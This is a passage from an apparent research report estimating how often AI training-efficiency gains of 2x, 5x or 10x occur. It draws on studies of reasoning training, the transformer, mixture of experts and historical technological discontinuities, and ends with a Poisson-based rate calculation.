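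They trained combinations of these at budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP, looking for the best model size each time, and tested the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOP, six years of progress in data gave a 12.0× gain, or about 1.5× per year, and six years of progress in recipes gave 3.7×, or about 1.24× per year.

The separate gains from data and recipe multiply to 44×, but when the researchers switched both together, efficiency rose 1.57× a year, which compounds to about 15×. They describe the gains as mostly independent because a formula that adds one effect for the data and one for the recipe explained 88% of the variation in scores. However, the formula describes test scores, and the same increase in score can correspond to different savings in compute. A 44× gain would also mean matching the 2019 result with 2.3 × 10^17 FLOP, near the bottom of the range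 they tested, where scores may be close to chance. The measured 15× is the better estimate of total progress.

The experiment probably exaggerates the importance of data for large models. A small model has little capacity, so the choice of training data matters a great deal. A large model can also learn from weaker text, and strict filtering may leave so little text that the model has to train on the same pages dozens of times. Recipes may matter more at scale, because many of the changes were meant to keep large training runs stable or make long texts practical. The experiment could not measure either benefit. It also left out synthetic data and new material from experts.

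Epoch AI argues that most recent progress came from data. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart, so progress of 10× a year would imply about a million-fold gain in efficiency, yet their designs aren't that different. Training data has changed much more, from barely filtered web pages to heavily processed and often synthetic text aimed at the tasks developers care about. Companies also spend heavily on data. Surge AI, which supplies human-written training data, has had revenue of more than $1 billion.

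Alibaba's Qwen3 has nearly the same architecture as Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 but does far better on benchmarks. However, Qwen3 was trained on more text, and much of that text resembles benchmark questions. Llama 2 may still be better at predicting obscure old forum posts, which no common benchmark tests. Epoch AI isn't sure that training data fully explains the gains, because some studies that tried to leave out distilled models and synthetic data still found very fast progress.

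There is little sign that data gains came in large steps. Progress in the 2026 experiment was uneven from year to year, since the Pile, a mix of 22 sources including patents, code and scientific papers, did much worse on OLMES than the older OpenWebText. But the total gain from data was 12×, so if one collection had been 10× better than the best earlier one, all the others together could have added only 1.2×. Each collection also combines several changes in scraping, filtering and selection, so even a large jump would be hard to credit to a single innovation.

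These gains may become harder to find. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that past improvements mostly brought training data closer to the best that human experts can produce. Filtering removes text far below that level, and expert demonstrations add text near it. To go higher, models must spend a lot of compute on thinking or practice to create better examples than any that exist. Forethought adds that data has been approaching this level for some time, so if progress hasn't slowed in those areas, the effect is probably small.

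### Gains after pre-training, before reasoning models

Between 2020 and 2023, researchers found many cheap ways to improve a model after its pre-training. Davidson and colleagues converted the results of more than a dozen into compute-equivalent gains. Most were above 5×, typically for less than 1% of the original training compute:

| Method | Largest gain | Gain on other tasks | One-time compute, as share of pre-training | Compute per answer |
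|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | over 26× (SuperGLUE, language understanding) | about 2× on two tests | none | 5× to 50× |
| Prompts to think step by step | over 67× (joining letters of words) | about 9× on some mathematics tests, less on others | none | up to 10× |
| Tools such as a calculator and search engine | over 20× (facts, mathematics, dates) | none in translation | 0.1% | unchanged |
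| Looking up similar text | 43× (predicting Wikipedia text) | almost none on two datasets | under 3.3% | under 1.1× |
| Explanations from a teacher model | about 10× (range of tests) | not listed | 2.5% | unchanged |
| Training on human instructions and preferences | over 3,900× (following instructions) | none on many language tests | 0.3% | unchanged |

Counting each of these as a step change would give several a year, but the largest gains are on tasks that closely match the method. Training a model to follow instructions improves its performance on instruction-following tasks, and a model that can look up text predicts Wikipedia better when it can find similar passages. The lookup method resembles the table of word sequences behind the sixfold step in the NanoGPT speedrun.

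The gains can't just be multiplied, either. Multiplying the figures above for examples in the prompt, step-by-step thinking and tools gives more than 4,600×, and nobody has shown a gain close to that on a broad set of tasks. Davidson and colleagues leave open how much the methods achieve together. They took their data from the papers that introduced the methods, and in an appendix they found smaller gains from step-by-step prompts when they used results from newer models.

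### How reasoning training works

Prompts to think step by step showed in 2022 that models solve more problems when they write out intermediate steps. OpenAI's o1, which the company introduced in September 2024, was the first model with extensive training in doing this well. The training uses reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. In GRPO, a method from DeepSeek, each round has four steps:

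1. The model writes several solutions to the same problem.
2. A program checks the final answers and gives each solution a reward r of 1 if it is right or 0 if it is wrong.
3. The software calculates how far each reward lies above or below the group's average, A = (r − average) / standard deviation.
4. It adjusts the parameters so that the tokens in solutions with a positive A become more likely and those in solutions with a negative A become less likely.

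If two of eight solutions are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The right solutions get an A of 1.7 and the wrong ones get −0.6. If all eight are wrong, every A is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The method therefore works only for a model that already sometimes succeeds, which helps explain why it became important so late. Epoch AI suspects it would have been a waste of time with a model as small as GPT-2.

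### The estimate of 10×

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (Ho and Berg, August 2025) estimated how much more pre-training compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. It fitted an S-shaped curve to the benchmark scores and pre-training compute of OpenAI's GPT models. On a difficult subset of GPQA, the curve implied that matching o1's score would have taken about 9× GPT-4o's pre-training compute. Across several pairs of models and three benchmarks, the gains were between 1× and 100×, with a central estimate of about 10×. The additional reasoning training probably used less than 20% as much compute as training the original model.

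To separate the effects of reasoning training and longer thinking, Ho and Berg compared Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which users can run with or without extended thinking. They assumed that the newer model was essentially the older one plus reasoning training. Training and longer thinking contributed about equally, so a total gain of 10× would be the product of about 3× from each.

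Extended thinking made Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 10 to 20 times as many tokens. A model with ten times the training compute would instead be about three times as large under Chinchilla scaling and need three times as much compute per token. For the same performance, the reasoning model would therefore use roughly three to six times as much compute per answer, which is worthwhile for a hard mathematics problem but not for a simple question.

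The comparison is very uncertain because the curves rest on few models and some benchmark questions may have been in the training data. Claude 3.7 Sonnet may have had other improvements, which would make the gain from reasoning training look too large. Newer GPT models also had better pre-training methods, so the fitted curve may overstate the benefit of compute alone, which would make the gain look too small. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists reasoning among the changes that can't really be expressed as efficiency gains. Nobody could have tested the equivalence at the high end, because there isn't enough text for a pre-training run many times larger than today's.

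Reasoning training brought broader gains than most earlier post-training methods, but the gains were uneven. Reasoning models did better than their ordinary counterparts on about 90% of the benchmarks that Epoch AI checked. They showed little improvement at writing fiction or guessing where a photograph was taken. They improved most at mathematics and programming, probably because software can check the answers.

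Trends over time fit this pattern. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had accelerated on three of four measures, all three weighted toward programming and mathematics. The fourth measure uses unusual machine-learning tasks that allow only five attempts and no outside tools. It showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

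If progress is 3× a year, a 10× gain equals 2.1 years of progress, which meets both a two-year threshold and a 10× threshold. If only the half of the gain that comes from training counts, the gain is about 3×, or one year of progress, and meets neither threshold. If progress is 10× a year, as Anson Ho estimates for recent software progress, the full gain is worth one year.

### How quickly others followed

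Reasoning training spread faster than any other large innovation since the transformer. DeepSeek's R1 came out four months after OpenAI's o1, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed a month later. Epoch AI has heard that Anthropic reproduced the basic method within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, which would make the true delays longer than these.

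R1 also took less compute than o1. Epoch AI estimates about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for R1, compared with a speculative 4 × 10^25 for o1. Much of that difference comes from the efficiency of R1's base model, DeepSeek-V3, rather than from a better way to train reasoning. Developers needed few new resources to follow, since they could add a comparatively small amount of training to a model they already had. Adoption took only about four months, so a 10× gain would have put the field about 1.7 years ahead of a trend of 3× a year, or about eight months ahead of a trend of 10× a year.

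## Jumps in other technologies and in earlier AI

The record of AI training efficiency covers less than fifteen years and contains only a few candidates for a step change. Researchers have found longer records in other fields, including bridges, explosives, chess programs and sorting algorithms. Some of these fields had large jumps, mostly in measures such as size or the speed of ocean crossings. Large jumps were rarer in measures of how well a product does its job, which are closer to training efficiency.

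### Ten jumps worth more than a century

AI Impacts studied 38 trends in 21 areas and measured how many years ahead of the earlier trend each new record was. It found 88 jumps of at least ten years, 39 of them of at least a hundred. Many occurred in trends so short or noisy that one odd data point means little. The researchers therefore judged which jumps were "robust", meaning clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend. Ten events produced robust jumps of more than a century:

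| Event | Year | Measure | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BC | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Ship size | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | The same | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed across the Atlantic | 351 |
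| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive power by weight | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| YBa2Cu3O7 | 1987 | Temperature of superconductors | 140 |

Four of the ten jumps come from three closely related trends in how fast passengers, messages and weapons crossed the Atlantic. The sizes of the jumps also depend on how the researchers extended each trend. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of the trend if ship sizes were growing linearly or exponentially. But Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, points out that the size of British warships had been growing along an even steeper curve, which would put the *Great Eastern* only 11 or 13 years ahead.

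On average, a trend had about a 0.1% chance per year of a large, robust jump. Such jumps accounted for 14% of total progress, and 32% of the trends had at least one. The 0.1% is an average of the trends' individual rates. Pooling all the years gives a lower rate, about 0.02%, because some trends go back thousands of years with very little data.

### Why 32% is an upper bound

AI Impacts' researchers found these trends by searching for inventions with a reputation for sudden progress and by paying other people for suggestions.

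Suppose 20 of 1,000 technological trends contain a large jump. If a search for promising cases turns up 38 trends, including 12 of those 20, then 32% of the cases found will contain a jump, compared with 2% of all trends. The 32% isn't a strict upper bound, however, because the researchers studied some trends for only part of their history and could have missed jumps. Selecting promising cases probably also inflates the 0.1% and the 14%.

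Progress looks smoother in research that starts from well-measured technologies. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020) cite reliable measurements for more than 30 technological domains, which suggest that each improves at a roughly constant yearly rate, though the rates differ widely. This sample may also be biased, because researchers can calculate such rates only for technologies with long performance records.

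### Nuclear weapons and the cotton gin

Over about a thousand years, chemical explosives went from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. At the old pace of 4× per thousand years, that gain would have taken about 5,600 years. AI Impacts' more detailed estimate is about 7,000 years.

Grace lists several possible reasons for such a large jump. Nuclear fission releases a form of energy that no earlier explosive had used. A chain reaction needs a minimum amount of material, so engineers couldn't start with very small bombs. By the time physicists recognized the possibility, it was already worth a huge effort, and the Manhattan Project then spent about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. Yet it isn't clear that the bombs were cheaper than conventional explosives for the same destructive power.

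An invention's reputation is a poor guide to how sudden its effect was. Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793, a machine that removes the seeds from cotton, is famous as a turning point. AI Impacts estimates that it was 10 to 25 years ahead of the trend in how much cotton one person could clean in a day, but does not consider the jump robust. Gins had been improving quickly before Whitney, and American cotton production was already growing about as fast as it did afterward. People kept using other methods for at least sixty years.

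### AlexNet and chess programs

Only two of the 38 trends concern AI, and neither contains a jump of ten years. One is the ImageNet contest, in which programs label photographs. In 2012 AlexNet got 16.4% of the images wrong, while every other team got at least 25% wrong. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* calculates the size of the jump in three ways:

| Quantity assumed to change by the same amount each year | Years of earlier progress |
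|---|---|
| Error rate | 3 |
| Logarithm of the error rate | 4 |
| 1 divided by the error rate | 6 |

The contest had begun only in 2010, so two years of data are far too few to show which assumption is right.

AlexNet was also not mainly a gain in training efficiency. In a 2013 email quoted in Grace (2013), *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Yann LeCun, who helped develop the type of network AlexNet used, credited a very fast program for graphics chips. He said it let the team train a fairly well-established kind of network in about a week on one machine, then spend eight months trying out improvements. On this account, much of the jump came from doing more computation.

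The other AI trend is the rating of the best chess program. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no jump equal to ten years' progress in the Swedish Chess Computer Association's ratings between 1984 and 2018. Only a four-year jump in 2008 stands out. That year the association moved to faster computers at about the same time as a new program, Rybka 3, took the lead.

Grace separates the effect of hardware from that of software. The average program on the list gained 120 rating points when the computers changed. Programs had been improving by about 50 points a year, so the hardware gain equaled about 2.4 years of progress, or more than half the jump. Ratings also jumped at around that time on two other lists where the computers had not changed, so some of the gain came from software.

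### A sample chosen without looking for jumps

Sempere (2020), in *Added techprior database*, tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list of histories of technology, whose editors were presumably not thinking about sudden progress. He read about each technology, mostly on Wikipedia, and judged that 19 had seen a discontinuity, 13 might have and 18 probably had not. He called 12 of the discontinuities big (24% of the 50 technologies), including those in aviation, printing, radar and aluminum production.

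Sempere guessed that a careful investigation would confirm large, robust jumps in a third of the 12, or four technologies in 50, which he rounds to 10%. A researcher at AI Impacts compared the two projects and found eight technologies in common. AI Impacts had found a large, robust jump in three of them. This fits Sempere's guess, but eight cases are too few to confirm it.

To estimate a yearly rate, Sempere left out printing and counted the years until each technology's first big discontinuity, starting from 1750 or from the technology's beginning if that was later. The average was 88 years, or roughly a 1% chance per year for a technology that has a discontinuity at all. Multiplying this by the 10% gives 0.1% a year for any given technology. The match with AI Impacts' 0.1% is partly luck, because if he had started from the first mention of each technology and included printing, the average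 wait would have been over 1,000 years and the result about ten times lower.

He then raised his estimate for AI to a 30% chance of a large, robust discontinuity, at about 2% a year if one happens, which gives 0.6% a year overall. He says he did not derive the adjustment in a principled way. One of his reasons for it was that GPT-3 might have been a discontinuity. Readers disputed that because OpenAI had improved its results by spending more on training, along an already known scaling law. GPT-3 was also oversized, which makes it a poor candidate for a jump in training efficiency.

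The classification also depends on one person's judgment, often without a specific measure of progress. For example, Sempere counted the transistor as a big discontinuity because a 1959 design made integrated circuits practical. A reader replied that the amount of computing a dollar could buy had grown at practically the same rate before and after that design.

### Gradual for specialists, sudden for others

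A more basic objection to this kind of research is that almost anything looks continuous to someone who searches enough archives and picks the right variable. A critic of Sempere's study pointed out that coronavirus cases followed a smooth curve, but the pandemic did not feel gradual. The critic suggested asking whether people outside a field had time to adjust their decisions. By that test, large European ships were a sudden change for the Aztecs, even though Europeans may have improved them gradually.

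Sempere replied that he had not explained jumps away like this. He counted radar as a discontinuity even though engineers had developed several versions during the Second World War, because progress was so fast. It also affected outsiders' decisions, since German submarines became much less effective. If he had wrongly dismissed some jumps as gradual, the true share of big discontinuities would be higher than 24%.

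This supports his count, but the critic is right that suddenness depends on the observer. Investors who sold Nvidia shares in January 2025, for example, were reacting partly to designs DeepSeek had already used in V2. A count of step changes in training efficiency can therefore be accurate and still understate how often AI progress surprises people outside the field.

### Algorithms for well-defined problems

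Training methods are algorithms, so the history of other algorithms may be a better comparison than ships or bridges. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) covers 113 families of algorithms, drawn from 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers. The algorithms in each family give exact solutions to one problem, such as sorting a list or finding the shortest route between two points. About half of the families improved little or not at all, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year on average. Algorithms improved in large, infrequent steps, unlike computer hardware, which improved smoothly over the same decades.

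The size of a step depends on the size of the problem. Suppose an old algorithm takes n² operations to process n items, and a new one takes n × log2(n). The new algorithm needs about 100 times fewer operations for 1,000 items and about 50,000 times fewer for a million. Sherry and Thompson found that 18% of the algorithm families they studied improved faster than hardware for problems with 1,000 items, and 43% did for problems with a billion.

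Their method favors large steps, however, because they counted an algorithm as an improvement only if it changed how the number of operations grows with the size of the problem. This happened an average of 1.44 times per family after the first algorithm. A refinement that halves the number of operations at every size does not count, yet many of the known gains in training efficiency are of this kind. The study shows that algorithms can improve in large steps, but it does not measure how much progress came from small ones.

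Grace looked at measured performance in six areas: logic problems, game playing, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, operations research and machine learning. Progress was mostly incremental and fairly smooth over several years. Better algorithms contributed 50% to 100% as much to this progress as better hardware did. AI Impacts cautions in *Trends in algorithmic progress* that nobody has updated these results to account for the faster progress in machine learning since 2013.

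Progress on the logic problems was slow on average but enormous on at least one problem, so the choice of cases matters a lot. The task is to determine whether any combination of true and false values can make a complicated formula true. In regular competitions, solving times fell by 5% to 15% a year, depending on the type of problem. But among the problems one researcher later picked to illustrate progress, the time for one fell from 1,805 seconds in 1994 to 0.11 seconds in 1996, a gain of about 16,000×. It is unclear which computers he used, but two years of better hardware could explain only a tiny part of that gain.

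### Citations as a measure of big advances

The economist Robin Hanson calls a field "lumpy" when a few big advances supply much of its progress. If AI research were unusually lumpy, one team could find a large advance and get far ahead of the others. In a 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he argued that citations can be used to check how lumpy a field is, because a lumpy field should have a few papers that collect an unusually large share of its citations.

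When each paper's citation count is divided by the average for its field and year, the distribution of citations is nearly the same in most disciplines, and the most-cited papers account for a fairly small fraction of the total. Hanson concludes that AI is probably no lumpier than other research. He accepts that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, was a lump, but thinks it was in line with the previous 70 years of progress in computing.

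This is weak evidence about the size of gains in training efficiency. When Hanson first proposed the test, he predicted the result for recent machine learning but did not measure it. He also acknowledged that citations might reflect a paper's rank within its field. The most important paper of the year would then get about the same share of citations whether its method cut compute by a factor of 2 or 100, although Hanson thinks this unlikely. A tool that saves 10% and works everywhere may also attract more citations than a method that saves 80% but is hard to use.

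### Which cases resemble training efficiency

AI Impacts sorted its trends by what they measure. "Features" are qualities that are good to have but not the main point of a product, such as a ship's size. "Performance" is closer to what the product is for.

| Type of measure | Trends | Jumps of at least 10 years | Jumps of at least 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features of products | 16 | 73 | 32 |
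| Technical features, such as light intensity | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| Performance of products | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Other | 8 | 5 | 4 |

(The performance row evidently leaves out two cotton gins from before Whitney's, which appear to be more than a thousand years ahead of trend but may only reflect missing data.)

Training efficiency belongs with measures of performance and cost, because it measures how cheaply a developer can get a given result and many developers compete to improve it. The Paris Gun is a poor comparison. Its shells went far higher than any before, but perhaps only because nobody had previously wanted a weapon with such poor accuracy and such a small payload. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* likewise concludes that jumps of more than about ten years of progress are rare in measures people naturally care about, although that threshold is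 too high for AI training.

Nuclear weapons are also a poor match for any AI advance on record so far. They improved on the best chemical explosives by more than 2,000×, while the transformer improved on the best alternatives of 2017 by 5× to 10×.

The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic has a closer counterpart in AI, which is reasoning training. Airplanes had been getting faster for years, but none could fly the roughly 1,600 miles between the continents. The first one that could crossed about four times as fast as the fastest ocean liner, so years of gradual improvement appeared as a single jump in the record for crossing speed. Reasoning training also depended on a threshold, because it works only on models that can already solve some of the problems they practice on. A method that needs better models or chips can bring a sudden gain once they are available.

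The transformer resembles algorithms whose advantage grows with problem size, but its advantage grows much more slowly. In the example above, increasing the old algorithm's budget from a million operations to 100 billion makes the gain about 170 times larger. The same 100,000-fold increase makes the fitted gap between transformers and LSTMs about 25 times larger.

Some jumps also marked the start of faster progress. Grace noticed a sharp change in the rate of progress in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the 1987 jump and by 5.7 degrees a year afterward. Ho and colleagues found weak evidence that the efficiency of language models also improved faster after 2017.

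Chess is probably the closest match, because its progress can be expressed as compute saved. In 1997 IBM needed a supercomputer to beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* estimates that a modern program, Stockfish 8, would have played at his level on a personal computer from 1994. It puts the total saving at two to three orders of magnitude. Over about two decades, that works out to efficiency gains of 26% to 41% a year, far slower than in AI training.

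The 2008 jump can be roughly converted into compute in the same way. Subtracting the effect of faster computers leaves about 80 of the 200 points above trend attributable to Rybka 3. Judging by the figures in Grace's report, doubling a processor's speed adds perhaps 30 to 60 points, so the new program had about the same effect as multiplying compute by 2.5 to 6. That is the largest jump in 34 years of chess ratings, and about the size of the transformer's gain over the best single translation models of its time.

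## Estimating how often large gains occur

The transformer is the only pre-training innovation since AlexNet in 2012 with good evidence of a gain of 10× or more, and its gain is that large only when compared with a plain LSTM. Reasoning training is a possible second case. These cases suggest a rate of about 0.1 to 0.2 such gains a year, or one every six to nine years. With so few cases, adding or removing one changes the rate a lot.

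### The candidates side by side

The dates in the last column are rough, because general use has no clear starting point.

| Innovation | Gain in training | Budget or model size tested | What it saves | Evidence | Years from first paper to general use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 5× to 10× over the best alternatives of 2017; 77× over a plain LSTM | 3 × 10^18 to 2 × 10^19 FLOP; the 77× is an extrapolation from smaller runs | Operations | Good that the gain is large, poor on its exact size | 1 to 3 |
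| Reasoning training | about 10×, half of it from longer answers | GPT-4o and similar models | Pre-training operations, but answers take more | Weak | under 1 |
| Mixture of experts | 5× to 7× | 5 × 10^21 FLOP | Operations, but needs more memory | Fair | about 8 |
| Chinchilla scaling | 1.6× to 3× | 3 × 10^23 to 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP | Operations | Good | about 1 |
| Distillation | up to 3×, ignoring the teacher's compute | up to 12.6 billion parameters | Operations, for small models | Good | about 4 |
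| RMSNorm before each block, rotary encoding, SwiGLU | 1.2× to 1.9× each | about 10^15 FLOP | Operations | Good, but only for tiny models | 2 to 4 |
| AdamW instead of SGD | 1.7× | about 10^15 FLOP | Operations | Fair | about 3 |
| Muon instead of AdamW | 1.1× to 1.4× | 1.2 to 1.4 billion parameters | Operations | Good | not yet general |
| 8-bit arithmetic | up to 1.75× | GPT-3's size | Time | Fair | 2 or more |
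| FlashAttention | 1.3× to 1.5× | 50 to 110 million parameters | Time | Good | under 1 |
| Multi-query attention | none | 50 to 110 million parameters | Time, when generating text | Good | about 3 |
| Sparse attention | none in a controlled test | 50 to 110 million parameters | Time, on long texts | Weak | not yet general |

The number of these 14 innovations that pass a threshold depends on how strictly one counts. A strict count compares the transformer with the best alternatives of 2017, leaves out the effect of longer answers, and uses the low estimates for Chinchilla scaling and distillation. A generous count uses the highest published estimates, including 20× for mixture of experts.

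| Threshold | Strict count | Generous count |
|---|---|---|
| At least 2× | 3 | 5 |
| At least 5× | 2 | 3 |
| At least 10× | 0 | 3 |

Sanderson and colleagues estimate a gain of 4.8× to 7× from sparse attention, which lets each token use only some of the earlier tokens. That would make it one of the large gains, but their lower figure counts model size twice. It comes from a 2019 model that matched the performance of one with twice as many parameters and took 0.55 units of time per training step instead of 1.33. They multiplied the two advantages, even though a smaller model takes less time per step partly because it is smaller. The time ratio alone is 2.4×. In their own experiments, sparse attention reduced efficiency to 0.52× for the smaller model and 0.96× for the larger one, although the method is meant for much longer texts.

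The table omits better data because its 12× gain over six years came from a series of datasets. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2024 study that claims a 10× gain for one filtered web dataset, DCLM, while most older web datasets in the study were within 3× of each other. Counting DCLM would add a case at the 10× threshold, but it combines several extraction and filtering steps.

Tokenizers, which split text into tokens, are an unlikely source of large gains. The highest estimate Gundlach and colleagues found is 1.68×. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that this figure compares good practice with the odd choice of using an English-only tokenizer on multilingual text. GPT-2's 2019 tokenizer and nanochat's recent one differ by at most 15% in how much they compress text.

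### A list based on use instead of fame

Most of the candidates above are well known, which makes large gains look more common than they are. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) gives a less selective list of 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and their predecessors, compiled from published descriptions of the models. Many are obscure, such as a way to remove duplicate lines from web pages.

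| Category | Innovations | Examples | Known gains of at least 2× |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training across many chips | 9 | Splitting a model's layers between chips | none |
| Architecture | 8 | Transformer, RMSNorm, DeepSeek's experts | transformer, mixture of experts |
| Cheaper training steps | 7 | FlashAttention, 8-bit arithmetic | none |
| Training method | 6 | AdamW, predicting several tokens at once | none |
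| Data and tokenization | 4 | Removing duplicate lines | none established |
| Scaling laws | 2 | Chinchilla | Chinchilla, for some models |

Of the 36 innovations on Barnett's list, one (3%) reaches a 10× gain, two (6%) reach 5× and three (8%) reach 2×. Barnett did not estimate the gains, so the ones used here come from other studies. Many of the items have not been tested separately, so a few more could exceed 2×.

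Thirteen of the 36 save time or memory by doing mathematically equivalent calculations more efficiently, so they don't change what the model learns. A multiplier understates the benefit of some of them, because a developer who couldn't spread a model over thousands of chips couldn't train it at all.

The list has its own biases. It covers only two families of open models and leaves out post-training, including reasoning training. Developers also tend to cite their own work, and 5 of the 17 innovations in DeepSeek-V3 came from DeepSeek.

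Large gains have not become more common as the number of innovations has grown. Of the 36 innovations, 21 date from 2022 to 2024, and there is no good evidence that any of those produced a 10× gain. The transformer was also one of the innovations that needed the least compute to develop. Its published experiments used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. One of the papers on predicting several tokens at once used almost 10,000 times as much, yet the technique barely improved text prediction in DeepSeek's tests. Barnett's compute figures cover only published experiments, so they leave out the failed attempts behind each innovation.

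### From a count to a yearly rate

The calculation in this subsection is original to this report. It treats large gains as a Poisson process, meaning that they occur independently of each other and at a constant average rate.

With n gains in T years, the simplest estimate of the rate is n/T. That works badly for small counts, since a record with no gains would imply that one can never happen. A Jeffreys prior, a standard starting assumption for an unknown rate, avoids this. In this case it has the same effect as adding half a gain to the record:

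average rate = (n + 0.5) / T

chance of at least one gain in the next t years = 1 − (T / (T + t))^(n + 0.5)

From 2012 to 2026, T is 14 years. If the transformer is the only gain of at least 10×, the rate is 1.5/14, or about 0.11 a year. The chance of another within five years is 1 − (14/19)^1.5, or 37%.

| What counts as a gain of at least 10× | Number | Rate per year | 90% range for the rate | Chance within five years |
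|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (strict count) | 0 | 0.04 | under 0.001 to 0.14 | 14% |
| Transformer | 1 | 0.11 | 0.01 to 0.28 | 37% |
| Transformer and reasoning training | 2 | 0.18 | 0.04 to 0.40 | 53% |
| Those two and mixture of experts | 3 | 0.25 | 0.08 to 0.50 | 66% |

The second row fits pre-training best. The third row is better for training as a whole, as long as the extra compute for longer answers is acceptable. The last row depends on the doubtful 20× estimate for mixture of experts. The prior matters less than the choice of row. Without the prior, one gain in 14 years would give a 30% chance instead of 37%.

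The estimated chance of a gain of at least 5× within five years is 53% using the count of two and 66% using the count of three. For a gain of at least 2×, it is 66% using the count of three and 81% using the count of five.

The assumption of a constant rate is doubtful. AI companies now have far more researchers and computing power than in 2012, which should raise the rate, but researchers may already have found the easiest improvements. If large gains were a fixed share of the innovations that developers adopt, the recent rate would be higher. Barnett's list has seven innovations a year from 2022 to 2024, and if one in 36 were a large gain, the rate would be 0.19 a year. But there has been no pre-training gain of this size in the nine and a half years since the transformer's publication. Counting only that period gives a rate of 0.05 a year and a 19% chance of a large gain within five years.

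One large gain may also depend on another. Reasoning training needed models that could already solve some problems, and developers built those models with transformers. Forethought suggests that larger budgets make new groups of algorithms worth using. If so, the number of large gains at past budgets is weak evidence of how many will occur at future ones.

The record for recent years may also be incomplete. A method from 2025 whose advantage grows with scale might give a 2× gain today and pass 10× only in the 2030s. Gundlach and colleagues warn that such methods can appear to give modest gains in small experiments, and some could reduce performance there.

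The rate also covers only the invention of a method. Mixture of experts would count as one event in 2017, even though most of its benefit arrived years later. Reasoning training, by contrast, spread within months. In protein structure prediction, a small academic team came close to reproducing DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, according to Epoch AI.

### Missing, bundled and overlapping gains

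Unpublished methods are the main reason the true rate could be higher. If the public record contained only half of all gains of at least 10×, the count would rise from one to two, and the chance of such a gain within five years would rise from 37% to 53%.

Even when outsiders can see a large difference in efficiency, they often can't tell what caused it. A reader of "The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)" compared DeepMind's Gopher from 2021 with Cerebras-GPT and Pythia, two open model families from 2023. Gopher reached the same scores on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, with roughly a tenth of the compute. The reader found no algorithm in DeepMind's paper that would explain the difference. The essay's author suggested training data as the cause, since Gopher's contained about 20 times as much text from books. The difference could have come from one secret method, better data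 or a dozen small choices.

The number of large gains depends on how innovations are grouped. DeepSeek-V3's 11× advantage over Llama 3.1 405B probably contains no single gain of 10×, so treating it as one innovation would inflate the count. Splitting innovations too finely can lower the count, because some ideas work only together. An analyst who divided the transformer into attention, normalization and a learning-rate schedule might find no large gain.

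The counts don't translate directly into total progress because the gains from different methods overlap. A method that saves 5× when tested alone would be counted even if it saved much less for developers who already used another method.

Some published gains also disappear at large scale. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, as saying that many innovations look good in small experiments but not in large ones. This lowers the count of real gains, especially small ones, since developers have already used large gains such as the transformer and mixture of experts in very large models.

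### How much of the total came from the transformer

A few innovations can supply most of the progress even if large gains are rare. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that training in 2023 was about 3,360× as efficient as training an LSTM with the same budget. They break this down into three factors:

| Source | Factor | Share of the logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|
| From an LSTM to a transformer with Kaplan's rule | 352× | 72% |
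| From Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla scaling | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else they include | 2.6× | 12% |

Because the factors multiply, each share is the logarithm of a factor divided by the logarithm of the total gain. The transformer's share is ln(352)/ln(3,360), which is 5.86/8.12, or 72%. Adding Chinchilla scaling brings the combined share to 88%. The remaining 2.6× is roughly the product of 2× for mixture of experts and 1.33× for the four smaller changes to the transformer.

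The transformer's share is more reliable than the total. When Gundlach and colleagues made the difference between the two scaling exponents 25% smaller or larger, holding the loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. The transformer's share ranges only from 63% to 78% if the other two factors stay the same. Using 2.3× for Chinchilla scaling, from the corrected formula, and 7× for mixture of experts would lower the share to 66%.

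The share of gains from the largest innovations also changes little with the compute budget. At about 10^15 FLOP, the modern transformer was 7.9× as efficient as the LSTM, or 16× after doubling the figure to account for mixture of experts. The architecture accounts for about 65% of the total gain, which is much smaller at this budget. In the first version of its paper, MIT FutureTech attributed 91% of the gains at 2 × 10^23 FLOP to the transformer and Chinchilla scaling together. Because the 91% comes from that earlier version, its difference from 88% is not just an effect of scale.

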